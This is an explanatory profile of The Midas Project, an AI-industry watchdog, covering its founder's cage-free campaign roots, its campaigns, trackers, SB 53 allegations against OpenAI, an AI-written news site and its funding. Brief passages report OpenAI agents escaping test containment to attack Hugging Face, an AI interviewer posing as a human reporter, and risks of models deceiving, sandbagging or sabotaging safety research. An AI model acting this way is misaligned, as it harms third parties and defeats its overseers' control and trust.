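# The Midas Project: why it was founded, how it works and who pays for it

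## Why did Tyler Johnston found The Midas Project, and how was it meant to work?

The Midas Project is a small US nonprofit that monitors companies developing artificial intelligence and publicises where they fall short on safety, openness and their own promises. It calls itself a "watchdog nonprofit" and has no legal power over these companies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, had worked in animal welfare, where he helped press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. He built The Midas Project on the same method.

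### Johnston's route to AI

Johnston studied English literature at Harvard College and considered journalism for a while. He spent a summer researching investment in alternative proteins as an intern at the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to conventional animal products. His first job after college was at The Humane League, an animal-welfare group that runs corporate campaigns, which organise public pressure on a single company to make it adopt a specific change. Johnston lists all three institutions on his profile at Manifund, a website where small projects raise money.

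Johnston described his work at The Humane League in an interview with Amber, a freelance writer, while he was still employed there. He was on the team that dealt directly with companies. Executives and supply managers would ask him what it took to install one housing system instead of another, or how the League's welfare standard compared with the National Chicken Council's lower one, and he wrote material to answer them. Much of it was meant to persuade companies before any public campaign began.

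The interview also shows that Johnston was thinking about AI well before he worked on it. He said that if he suddenly became a grantmaker, AI risk and other concerns about the long-term future would probably get the largest share of the money. He stayed with animals because he cared more about them and because his skills fitted the work, and he expected to remain there unless his values changed radically. He already thought AI mattered, so to move into the field he needed to think that a corporate campaigner could be useful there.

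### The cage-free precedent

The Humane League began with demonstrations on subjects like fur, then used leaflets and recipes to try to persuade individuals to go vegan. Around 2015 it turned to companies. Johnston told Amber this was because an advocate can try to change the minds of ten million consumers or a dozen executives, and the executives are much easier to reach.

The League's staff first approached a company in private. They told it that reform was possible, that its customers wanted it, and that keeping hens in battery cages (small wire cages that give each bird less space than a sheet of paper) was wrong. This was enough to persuade some executives. Johnston repeated a colleague's story of a manager at a large fast-food chain who cried on a call after learning how the chain's birds lived. If prolonged outreach failed, the League went public with demonstrations, opinion pieces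 in local newspapers and social media posts, until bad publicity cost the company more than giving up eggs from caged hens would.

The method spread because the League could then point competitors to what had happened to the first company. Johnston called this having a "credible threat", meaning that a company believes campaigners can and will damage its reputation if it refuses. Once companies believed this, he said, "it's cheaper for them to avoid the campaign even starting". One public campaign could therefore lead many other companies to concede quietly, as long as the League kept its reputation for never giving up.

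He cited the cage-free share of the flock as evidence. It had risen only from 3% to 5% before 2015, but reached 36% by the time of the interview. The share has kept rising. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) estimated that there were 148.8 million cage-free hens in June 2026, about 48% of the 312 million hens that USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) counted laying table eggs on 1 July. Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* gives the same share for May.

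Johnston also said that 94% of consumers find battery cages unacceptable once they learn how little space the birds have. The Humane League (2026) now uses a lower figure, 85% of Americans. The wording of the question may explain much of the difference. Both figures are large majorities, but both are quoted here from campaigners, and neither measures whether people buy cage-free eggs when they cost more.

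Whether companies kept their pledges is a better test of the campaigns than the number of hens, because pledges were the campaigns' direct result. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal groups, tracks these pledges. Sarfas reports in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that companies had met 92% of the pledges that fell due in 2024 or earlier. When Betts posted the same result on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader fairly objected that the rate counts companies, not hens, so it would overstate the movement's success if the companies that failed buy more eggs than those that succeeded.

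It also leaves out the pledges due in 2025, where the record is worse. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026), a Humane League release on US food manufacturers, reports that Hershey, Danone, Hain Celestial and Campbell's had finished switching to cage-free eggs, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had removed their policies and missed the deadline. The supermarket chain Kroger missed it too, as Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release, names ten multinationals that had promised cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and had not confirmed doing it in Asia. Unilever, one of the ten, reports that its eggs are 100% cage-free in Europe and North America but 7% in Asia and Oceania on its latest figure, and has said that it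 will end its global commitment. The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* counts it among six global brands walking away from their pledges.

The campaigns may also not have caused all of the change. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, an analysis of corporate outreach data for animal advocates, warns that legislation could account for some of the rise in commitments, since ten US states have banned battery cages, restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, or both. Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*, reporting on a USDA study, likewise credits state policies alongside those of retailers, food service providers and manufacturers. The sharp turn around 2015 still makes it hard to believe that the campaigns had no effect. But they worked alongside law, and Johnston later gave the absence of law as his reason for bringing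 the method to AI.

Some animal advocates dispute the value of switching to cage-free housing. PETA's *The Failure of Cage-Free Housing Systems to Reduce Overall Hen Suffering* (2026) argues that the switch brought minimal welfare gains at best, and in some cases new or worse problems, because the industrial barns are crowded and badly designed. If PETA is right, the campaigners won the switch but it helped hens much less than they wanted.

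### The argument of June 2024

*Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024) appeared on 13 June 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Johnston wrote that the risks of AI are at least partly the result of a market failure, in which ordinary competition and buying lead to an outcome that most of the people involved would not choose. He argued that companies are in an arms race, so even the most safety-minded company has to hurry and cut corners. Consumers, in his account, broadly agree that the risks are serious and that the industry should slow down, but nothing in their daily use of AI products lets them act on that view.

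He wrote that consumers lack a "Schelling point", a game theory term for an option that people settle on without consulting one another because each expects the others to settle on it too. One customer who gives up a product over safety changes nothing, but a campaign that names one company and makes one demand gives many mildly worried people a common target and a common request.

Johnston said that regulation, the usual answer to a market failure, was the solution he found most promising. He did not rely on it because governments were moving too slowly and AI safety was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not settled on basic methods and nobody knew which guardrails would prove most useful. This uncertainty made it hard to campaign for specific guardrails, so Johnston demanded a procedure instead. He wanted companies to test their systems for dangerous abilities before release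 and publish their testing policies. This is sensible, but a testing policy protects people only if the tests can find the danger and the company acts on the results.

With no law in place, companies had to write their own safety rules. Johnston hoped for a "race to the top" in which they would compete for public trust by being safer than one another, but he conceded that they did not yet have the incentive to do so. The Midas Project's campaigns were meant to create that incentive by drawing public attention to the least responsible companies and calling on them to catch up with the industry standard, beginning with Cognition, a startup that makes an autonomous coding agent.

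However, pressure on laggards pulls the bottom of an industry towards whatever standard the leaders have set, and gives the leaders little reason to raise it. The egg campaigners avoided this problem because they chose the standard themselves, and anyone could understand a demand for no cages. Johnston seems to have run into the problem fairly soon. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. When the deadline arrived, Johnston observed that many people's hopes for these documents rested on a race to the top, and added, "I don't sense much urgency or rigor here". He thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

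Johnston had most clearly changed his mind about consumers. While still in animal advocacy, he told Amber he was unsure whether a public outreach campaign on AI risk would be useful. "I don't know if we're ready for that", he said, and he thought a few book authors probably accounted for most of the good that communicators could do. He also found risks to humanity's survival much less intuitive to people than the suffering of farm animals. He did not explain the change of mind when he announced The Midas Project. The two positions are compatible, since people may say they are worried when asked and still do nothing. But his earlier doubt points to a real weakness in the analogy with animal campaigns. Campaigners against battery cages had photographs of hens and a public that already disapproved, so they only had to connect that disapproval to the eggs at a local fast-food restaurant, whereas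 a company's failure to publish a testing policy is much harder to show in a picture.

### When a company gives way

A theory of change is the chain of causes by which an organisation expects its work to produce the result it wants. Johnston gave his in words, but the central step is simple enough to write as an inequality. Let C be what the reform costs the company, D the damage that a successful campaign would do to it, and p the probability, as the company judges it, that refusing will bring that damage about. Refusing then has an expected cost of p × D, and a company that cares only about money gives way when

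C < p × D

or, put differently, when p is greater than C divided by D. Campaigners can lower C by asking for less or by helping with the change. They can raise D by choosing a company whose customers care. Winning in public raises p, and it does so for companies that the campaigners have never contacted.

In an example with invented numbers, a reform would cost Firm A $2 million and a successful campaign against the firm would cost it $20 million. Nobody has run such a campaign in the industry, and Firm A puts the chance of a successful one at 4%. Its expected loss from refusing is $0.8 million, so it refuses. Campaigners then launch one, the press covers it, and Firm A raises its estimate to 50%. Its expected loss is now $10 million, so it accepts the reform. Three other firms that have been watching each raise their own estimate from 4% to 15%.

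| Firm (all numbers invented) | Cost of reform | Damage from a campaign | Probability at which it gives way | Expected loss at 4% | Expected loss at 15% | After Firm A concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $2m | $20m | above 10% | $0.8m | $3m | Reforms |
| C | $6m | $20m | above 30% | $0.8m | $3m | Refuses |
| D | $2m | $5m | above 40% | $0.2m | $0.75m | Refuses |

Firm B reforms even though no one has campaigned against it, which is the effect Johnston had seen with eggs. Firm C holds out because the reform is expensive, and Firm D holds out because its customers would hardly notice a scandal.

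The arithmetic also shows why a weak campaign may achieve nothing, since Firm B behaves the same at 9% as at 4%. Johnston made the same point later in 2024 in The Midas Project's fundraising appeal on Manifund, where he wrote of "threshold effects", a critical mass that campaigns need before companies take the threat to their reputation seriously. This is also why he wanted to begin with a small company. He wrote in the announcement that the resources needed to win probably grow with the size of the target, and that animal groups had started with local restaurants that served foie gras before they took on McDonald's. A defeat would show every other firm that it could safely wait, so he said that the group did not plan to let up on a target until it had won.

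The probability p is the chance that campaigners will pick this company multiplied by the chance that they will then succeed. In the example, Firm B might have put both chances at 20% beforehand, which gives 4%, and at 30% and 50% afterwards, which gives 15%. A famous victory greatly raises the estimated chance of success. The chance of being picked depends on how many campaigns the group can run, so a very small group facing a whole industry cannot raise it much.

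The inequality also depends on the assumption that the pressure stops once a company gives in. A food company could believe this, because the League asked for something definite and moved on once it had it. AI companies had some reason to doubt it. When Johnston founded The Midas Project, he was also a volunteer and board member of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, and he said so in a footnote to the announcement. His new group asked for much less than that, but a suspicious executive might have expected more demands to follow the first, and a concession is worth less to a company if the pressure continues.

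Companies may also fail to keep their pledges, since most of the expense comes after signing, when the threat may have faded. The companies that dropped their egg pledges around the 2025 deadline fit this pattern, although supply and prices also played a part. Campaigners can at least measure progress on eggs. Marriott reports that 59.13% of its egg spending at managed hotels in Greater China was cage-free in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz, so anyone can see how far it has to go. No comparable number shows whether an AI company seriously tested a model before releasing it, so a company could technically meet a demand for a safety policy with very little effort.

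### Staff, regulators and business customers

The sharpest criticism of the analogy came from a reader commenting under the announcement. The reader suggested that AI companies are probably much more afraid of losing employees to rivals than food companies are, and probably worry about regulation too, while public image may matter to them much less. On this view, a campaign should address employees, regulators and investors more than the public.

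Johnston agreed with much of this and called the advice about employees and other stakeholders well taken, but he did not say how it would change his plans. In the Manifund appeal, he said one of the strongest arguments against funding the work was that it might polarise staff at AI companies and turn them away from safety concerns. A hostile campaign may therefore be most likely to put off employees, the people with the most leverage over an AI company.

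The same reader doubted that corporate campaigns work on companies that sell to other businesses, as makers of coding agents seemed to do. Johnston replied that animal groups had done best in foodservice, with the contractors that run canteens for hospitals and universities. Such a contractor has few customers, each worth a great deal, so it is especially threatened by the prospect that one university might take a multi-million-dollar contract to a competitor with higher standards. The university cares partly because its students do, so Johnston saw business suppliers as "just one degree removed" from public opinion.

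The reader objected that the real target in those cases was the university, which does deal with the public. Johnston answered that the target is the institution that campaigners name and that can end the campaign by agreeing to the demand. He then cited evidence he considered much stronger. The pledge tracker Chicken Watch had counted 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, some of which plainly sell to other businesses. The reader withdrew the objection.

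I would not go quite so far as the reader did, if a sceptic may borrow the first person for a moment,

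## What has it done since, and how has its mission changed?

### The campaign against Cognition

Cognition, the group's first target, was a test of Johnston's claim that public pressure can influence companies that sell mainly to other businesses. The startup was less than a year old, and investors valued it at $2 billion. Its product, Devin, is a coding agent, a program that browses the web, writes code and runs it largely on its own. The Midas Project said at the launch that it could find no safety policy from Cognition and that the company had not answered its emails.

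The group wanted Cognition to publish a safety policy based on risk evaluations, as most leading AI companies had done or promised to do. Supporters could sign a petition, post about the campaign, or email and call people who might influence the company.

One commenter under the announcement thought Cognition was the wrong target. It built a product on other companies' models, probably using less than 1% of the computing power that went into training them, whereas developers like OpenAI train large general-purpose models themselves. The commenter argued that much of the danger from deceptive AI would come from the models those developers use internally for research. The commenter also thought companies like Cognition would probably be sold to a larger firm or fade away, so a victory over one of them might not last.

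Johnston replied that he basically agreed about the relative importance of foundation model developers. He had chosen Cognition for tactical reasons: it made high-risk systems, was far behind on safety, and was too small to ignore a campaign. The group was also doing some smaller-scale work on OpenAI and meant to build up to the biggest companies. This is a reasonable defence, but it depends on winning, because Cognition mattered mainly for the example its surrender would set for larger firms.

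Cognition released an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for customers but does not commit the company to testing anything. This did not meet the campaign's demand, which concerned Cognition's own conduct.

Johnston acknowledged this in The Midas Project's fundraising appeal on Manifund later that year. He wrote that the group did not have "a strong track record of success on our key goals", meaning important changes to how AI companies govern themselves and evaluate risks. Without signs of clear impact, he said, it would at some point consider closing or moving to other issues or strategies. He blamed the group's reputation and programmes, which were still too weak to influence these companies. He may be right, but the result fits just as well with AI startups caring less about their public image than restaurants do, and one campaign is not enough to tell which explanation is better.

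Johnston had planned to keep up the pressure until the group won, but by March 2026 its home page no longer listed the Cognition campaign among its initiatives.

### From demands to records

The Manifund appeal also describes what the group had begun to do instead. In 2024 the group co-led a petition accusing OpenAI of slowly abandoning its safety and nonprofit mission, signed a campaign against political deepfakes on social media, and set up an online activism platform that attracted about 60 users. It also built a tool, now called Watchtower, for monitoring changes to AI companies' safety policies.

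Watchtower uses the companies' own published documents as evidence. A company can quietly delete a promise from a web page, and few people will notice unless somebody kept the earlier version. Comparing the two versions makes the deletion hard to dispute. The reason for it is much more open to argument, and a change in wording does not prove that anyone inside the company behaved differently.

The group has criticised changes of this kind at more than one company. The Midas Project's *How Anthropic’s AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, weakened its safety policy with last-minute changes. It also argues that Anthropic set the level of danger that would trigger extra safeguards implausibly high, and that unclear language made the company harder to hold to account.

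The Seoul Tracker, released in February 2025, compares companies' policies with their promise at the Seoul summit to adopt "red line" policies, which identify risks too severe to accept and explain how the company will test for them. The group divided the promise into five components and graded each company on them. The Midas Project (2025) reported that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every component, but it credited many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

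The tracker is most useful for showing that a company can publish a policy without keeping the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. A count like this doesn't distinguish a vague policy from a rigorous one. But the tracker's grades depend on the grader's judgement, and Johnston himself told readers not to take them too seriously. The grades also mostly reflect the policies as written, because outsiders seldom see how companies apply them.

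The OpenAI Files, which the group published in 2025 with the Tech Oversight Project, collects press reports and insiders' accounts that raise concerns about OpenAI's governance, its leaders' integrity and its internal culture. The Midas Project calls it the most comprehensive collection of such concerns to date, and uses it to argue that OpenAI has drifted from its original mission. It saves journalists and officials a great deal of searching. However, it presents only the case against OpenAI, and each item is only as reliable as the reporter or insider who supplied it.

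In the same period the group helped organise an open letter with seven questions about OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and critics feared that the new structure would weaken the nonprofit's control over the business. More than 10,000 people signed, including Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees. The letter was closer to a campaign than the trackers were, since it publicly pressed one company for something specific, but it asked only for information. OpenAI went ahead with the restructuring and also served the group with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents.

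None of this work has clearly led an AI developer to change its conduct. Cognition's acceptable use policy is still the only concession that Johnston has plausibly linked to the group's pressure, and it was not the one he wanted. In March 2026, the group described its reports and reported signature counts on its home page but did not claim that any company had reformed.

The industry seems to have moved the other way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a review for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. The companies might have retreated further without outside scrutiny, but there is no good way to check.

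### Allegations under California law

A California law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), has given the group's monitoring a possible legal use since it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance. Companies still choose most of their own rules, but breaking them can now lead to a fine.

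The Midas Project made its first allegation within weeks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, meaning the model might help someone do significant harm. The group argued that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required a model with this rating to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have added these safeguards before release.

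OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The second point seems stronger, because OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so its defence relied on indirect tests and its own reading of an unclear rule. But the same ambiguity makes it harder to prove that OpenAI broke the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel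 of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity in them.

The group made a simpler allegation in September. In May OpenAI had published the document that SB 53 requires, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out risk tiers for four dangers:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, meaning that an AI system escapes human direction

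OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in every category, with different precautions at each tier. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

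OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices met specific regulations. The Midas Project objects that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

The September allegation is the stronger of the two because it depends much less on interpretation. Anyone can check the safety reports for the tiers. OpenAI could still have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, and a court might have to decide whether the law allows that.

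California has not publicly acted on either allegation. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced that Rob Bonta, the attorney general, had sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026. The suit concerns an incident in July in which OpenAI's experimental agents reached the internet during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

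The Midas Project may not have prompted this suit, although Bonta also accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face also gave the state ample reason to sue on its own.

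### Model Republic and the Acutus investigation

The group's newsletter, Model Republic, publishes investigations of the AI industry and its politics. In April 2026 it published Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, about a news site called The Wire by Acutus. A "Michael Chen" at Acutus had emailed Calvin to request an interview about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email came from a generic address, gave the article's loaded title in advance and offered only a written exchange. Johnston could not find any such reporter, so he began investigating the site.

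Acutus had published 94 articles in less than four months, with no bylines or named editors. Johnston ran all of them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classified 69% as fully AI-generated, another 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human-written. Detector errors alone are unlikely to explain this result, because even a detector that wrongly flagged one human article in ten would have flagged only about nine of the 94 if humans had written them all.

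The site's code is better evidence. Johnston found parts of a private editorial tool in the program that visitors' browsers download to run the site's pages. They included a field for background information that the AI would use to write a story, a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and references to an "AI interviewer". Johnston concluded that "Michael Chen" was almost certainly this interviewer.

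The site also exposed records of how its operators had reviewed each article. An automated reviewer listed problems, and the operators typically resolved the rest within 44 seconds of the first, then published about 10 seconds later. The reviewer's overall verdict on 42 articles was still that they needed revision. Johnston called his reconstruction of the process a best guess, but the labels and timestamps leave little doubt that Acutus was built to generate news with very little human work.

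The code does not show who paid for the site, so Johnston relied on a chain of associations to link the funding to Leading the Future, a super PAC with $125 million. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

| Link in the chain | Johnston's evidence | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Acutus to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican PR firm | Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or shared two of the four tweets he found linking to the site; several stories favoured Novus's clients; one quoted Hynes as a source | Whether Novus owns or runs Acutus |
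| Novus to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm | Novus names Targeted Victory as a client | What work Novus does for it |
| Targeted Victory to Leading the Future | Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC | Whether the super PAC paid for Acutus or knew about it |

The connection to Novus is fairly convincing because several independent details point to the same firm. The evidence that an AI super PAC was behind the articles is much weaker, since a client that paid the firm for some other job would appear on the same client list. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI, while others favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency, property groups and Republican Senate candidates. The articles look more like the work of a PR firm serving a range of clients than a project of one super PAC, though the super PAC could have been among those clients.

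Johnston qualified the accusation in his text with "If I'm right", but his subtitle was bolder, saying that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site. He identified the super PAC's main funders as Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm a16z, and said that OpenAI's political chief had guided the group's creation. These close ties do not show that OpenAI itself paid for anything.

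The article includes no response from Hynes, Novus, Targeted Victory, Leading the Future or OpenAI. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*, a follow-up from August 2026, reports that Leading the Future and OpenAI both distanced themselves from the site, but quotes neither. It says they may have been telling the truth, but elsewhere describes Acutus as backed by massive companies and super PACs. That description presents Johnston's inference as fact without adding any evidence.

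One reader of Johnston's article praised the research but thought Acutus was largely inconsequential and looked like the work of someone unprincipled and ignorant of journalism. Acutus did have a tiny audience. The reader also complained that Model Republic's "About" page did not name an author, and wanted the writer to explain who he was and where his funding came from. This is a fair request of a publication that had just criticised another site for anonymity, although Johnston did sign the article. He also disclosed a personal stake, writing that an anonymous account he linked to the same political network had been attacking him on Twitter.

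By August, Acutus had published no new articles since the investigation appeared, according to Plagiarism Today. This is the clearest change in behaviour to follow the group's work, but Acutus is not an AI developer and had few readers.

### How the mission changed

In June 2024 The Midas Project introduced itself as "a new AI safety organization" that used public advocacy to encourage stronger self-governance at companies with high-risk AI products. It now calls itself a watchdog and says it wants AI to benefit everyone, not only the companies that build it.

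The group was already using the new description in its February 2025 press release for the Seoul Tracker, eight months after the launch and before The OpenAI Files or Model Republic existed. The timing suggests that the disappointing campaign against Cognition influenced the change more than the later disputes with OpenAI did, although Johnston has not explained why the description changed.

The newer mission, about who benefits from AI, can include subjects that the older one, about high-risk products, did not obviously cover, such as a company's legal structure, the honesty of its executives or a fake news site with stories about pharmacies. The group now lists countering "corporate propaganda" among its activities. The broader mission also lets the group follow companies into politics, where they can influence legislation, which Johnston always preferred to voluntary promises. But it makes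 success harder to define, because it is easier to check whether Cognition has published a safety policy than whether AI benefits everybody.

The Midas Project remains concerned with safety, as the SB 53 allegations show, and still says it favours technology but worries about how companies develop it. On its website in March 2026, it still described identifying and spreading good safety practices as the most important part of its work, although most of its prominent projects document what companies have done wrong. It also still promised to publicly press companies until they adopt the necessary safeguards, now by mobilising their employees as well as their customers.

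## Who runs it and who pays for it?

The group's legal name is The Midas Project, Inc., and it is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Its tax number, listed on the donation site Every.org, is 99-2326977. The IRS approved its charitable status in late 2024, a few months after the launch. Donors can therefore deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and Johnston said most mainstream philanthropic organisations require this status before they will consider a grant.

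In return, the group must stay out of elections and limit its lobbying. It may accuse OpenAI of breaking the law or investigate a super PAC, but it may not tell readers to vote against the candidates that super PAC supports.

### One employee

When Johnston wrote the Manifund appeal in late 2024, he was the director and only full-time employee, with some help from volunteers. His first priority was to hire a colleague, ideally a co-founder or programme director, followed by a full-time campaigner and then paid help with the group's homemade websites, which he feared looked amateurish. He found it hard to run the group alone and thought another $30,000 would be enough to hire a second person.

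A year later Johnston was still the only employee, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge. By then the group had released the Seoul Tracker and The OpenAI Files, which is impressive for a group with one employee. But no other employee could check his work, which is a real weakness in a group that publishes accusations.

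The Midas Project's job advert *Program Manager*, with a deadline of 15 November 2025, offered $80,000 to $130,000 a year for a remote, full-time generalist. The manager would help with investigations, write, run the volunteer network, raise money and do other work as needed. Benefits included up to $1,000 a month towards health insurance and a matching pension contribution of up to 5% of salary.

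With these benefits and the smaller allowances in the advert, the job would cost about $93,000 in its first year for a single person at the bottom of the pay range, and about $151,500 for someone with a family at the top, before payroll taxes. Even the lower figure is more than the group took in during 2024, so the group must have raised much more money in 2025, or expected to. The advert does not show that anyone got the job.

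A nonprofit corporation also has a board of directors, which must oversee the person in charge. The group's Every.org page doesn't list any directors or staff.

### Where the money comes from

The known sums are small, and most of the figures come from Johnston himself:

- **June to late 2024:** the group worked with less than $25,000, according to the Manifund appeal.
- **Second half of 2024:** it won a grant of $31,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises the assessment of grant applications for wealthy donors. The donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
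- **Late 2024:** it had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year at its existing size, and asked for another $119,000 on Manifund.
- **2024 as a whole:** its income was below $75,000, as Johnston told Field.
- **Undated:** a supporter's fundraiser on Every.org, shared with another nonprofit, had raised $490 from five people.

These figures are consistent, since $25,000 spent and $50,000 held or promised add up to $75,000. The Midas Project said in the appeal that its main source of money so far had been individual donors. But the Tallinn grant was its largest from any institution and probably made up a large part of that year's income.

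The fund's twelve assessors were divided among three tracks. Each estimated how much good every further dollar would do at each applicant, and the fund used these estimates to simulate many ways of dividing the money. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that The Midas Project's whole $31,000 came from the Main Track. The two smaller tracks, named for fairness and freedom, recommended nothing for the group, and nor did a simulated assessor that averaged everyone's estimates recommend anything.

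The fund then calculated what it would have recommended with a larger budget. An extra $5 million for the round would have brought The Midas Project no further recommendation, and an extra $10 million would have brought it $40,000 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round*, 2024). Even then it would have had less than half of the $150,000 it had requested. Some assessors evidently thought the work worth supporting but expected the next few million dollars to do more good elsewhere.

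Johnston did not know why the fund had met only part of his request. He had heard that some institutions find groups like his hard to support because the work is "so adversarial", which exposes a funder to legal trouble and damage to its reputation. A foundation that works with AI companies on research, for example, might not want them to see that it had funded a campaign against them. This is plausible, but the group was also new, had one employee and had not won its first campaign, any of which could put off a funder that did not object to confrontation.

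The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grants to the group for 2025 or 2026. The group may not have applied. Given the salary it advertised in 2025, it quite likely found other donors who do not publish their grants.

The Midas Project states on its Every.org page that it does not accept direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, or gifts from their leaders. It may also refuse any gift that could reasonably compromise its editorial independence, or appear to.

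This rule is sensible for a watchdog but leaves some room for judgement, because it does not expressly cover ordinary employees of AI companies or investors in them. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first large investment round, so the group's biggest known grant came from someone with a financial interest in a company it monitors. The group still attacked Anthropic's safety policy in 2025, but the connection is relevant to whether it treats Anthropic more gently than OpenAI.

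### The OpenAI subpoenas

The Midas Project's funding became a legal question on 19 August 2025, when a man knocked on the door of Johnston's home in Oklahoma with documents from OpenAI. Johnston was travelling in California and heard about it from his roommate. According to Field, OpenAI had hired a process server, someone paid to deliver legal papers, from a local firm called Smoking Gun Investigations. Two 15-page subpoenas then arrived by email, one for the group and one for Johnston personally. Landymore later wrote in Futurism that OpenAI representatives came to Johnston's door in the autumn, which makes the visit sound more dramatic than it was. Johnston still found it "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address.

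Neither Johnston nor his group was a party to the lawsuit that led to the subpoenas. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company. OpenAI had countersued, accusing him of harassment. If Musk had secretly paid for criticism of the restructuring, that might have helped OpenAI prove its case.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the subpoenas in a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*. He wrote that several organisations, some "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, describes Kwon as playing down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

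Johnston denied receiving any money from Musk. He wrote that if OpenAI had asked only about that, he would have answered "man I wish". In its subpoenas, OpenAI also demanded that the group disclose all its funding sources, including how much each donor had given and when, and hand over all its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance, its structure and any possible change to that structure. Johnston said that in practice this meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public with whom the group had discussed the restructuring.

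The OpenAI Files had drawn on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and the group also held private information about people who signed its open letter. A full answer would have given OpenAI the names of people who had criticised it in confidence, and made others less willing to talk to the group.

Kwon's case was weaker against The Midas Project than against some of the other recipients. At least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas, including Encode, which had filed a brief in the lawsuit supporting some of Musk's arguments. Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee, pointed out that The Midas Project had filed no such brief and had publicly criticised Musk. Page thought OpenAI was entitled to relevant evidence about Musk if its requests were narrow and had some basis, but not to a general list of its critics' funders. He was not neutral,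 since he had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on a letter opposing the restructuring. But his distinction is a good one, and it explains why OpenAI could fairly ask about Musk's money even though most of the subpoena was unfair.

The group's age is also poor evidence of a link to Musk. It was 14 months old when the subpoenas arrived, and it had spent its first month campaigning against Cognition.

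Johnston's own argument was less convincing. He told Field that OpenAI could have looked up the group's Form 990, the yearly return that US nonprofits file with the tax authority, and seen that it had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," he said. This is a good reply about 2024, but The OpenAI Files and the open letter both came out in 2025. A return for 2024 could not show who was paying for the group by then, though none of this suggests that it was Musk.

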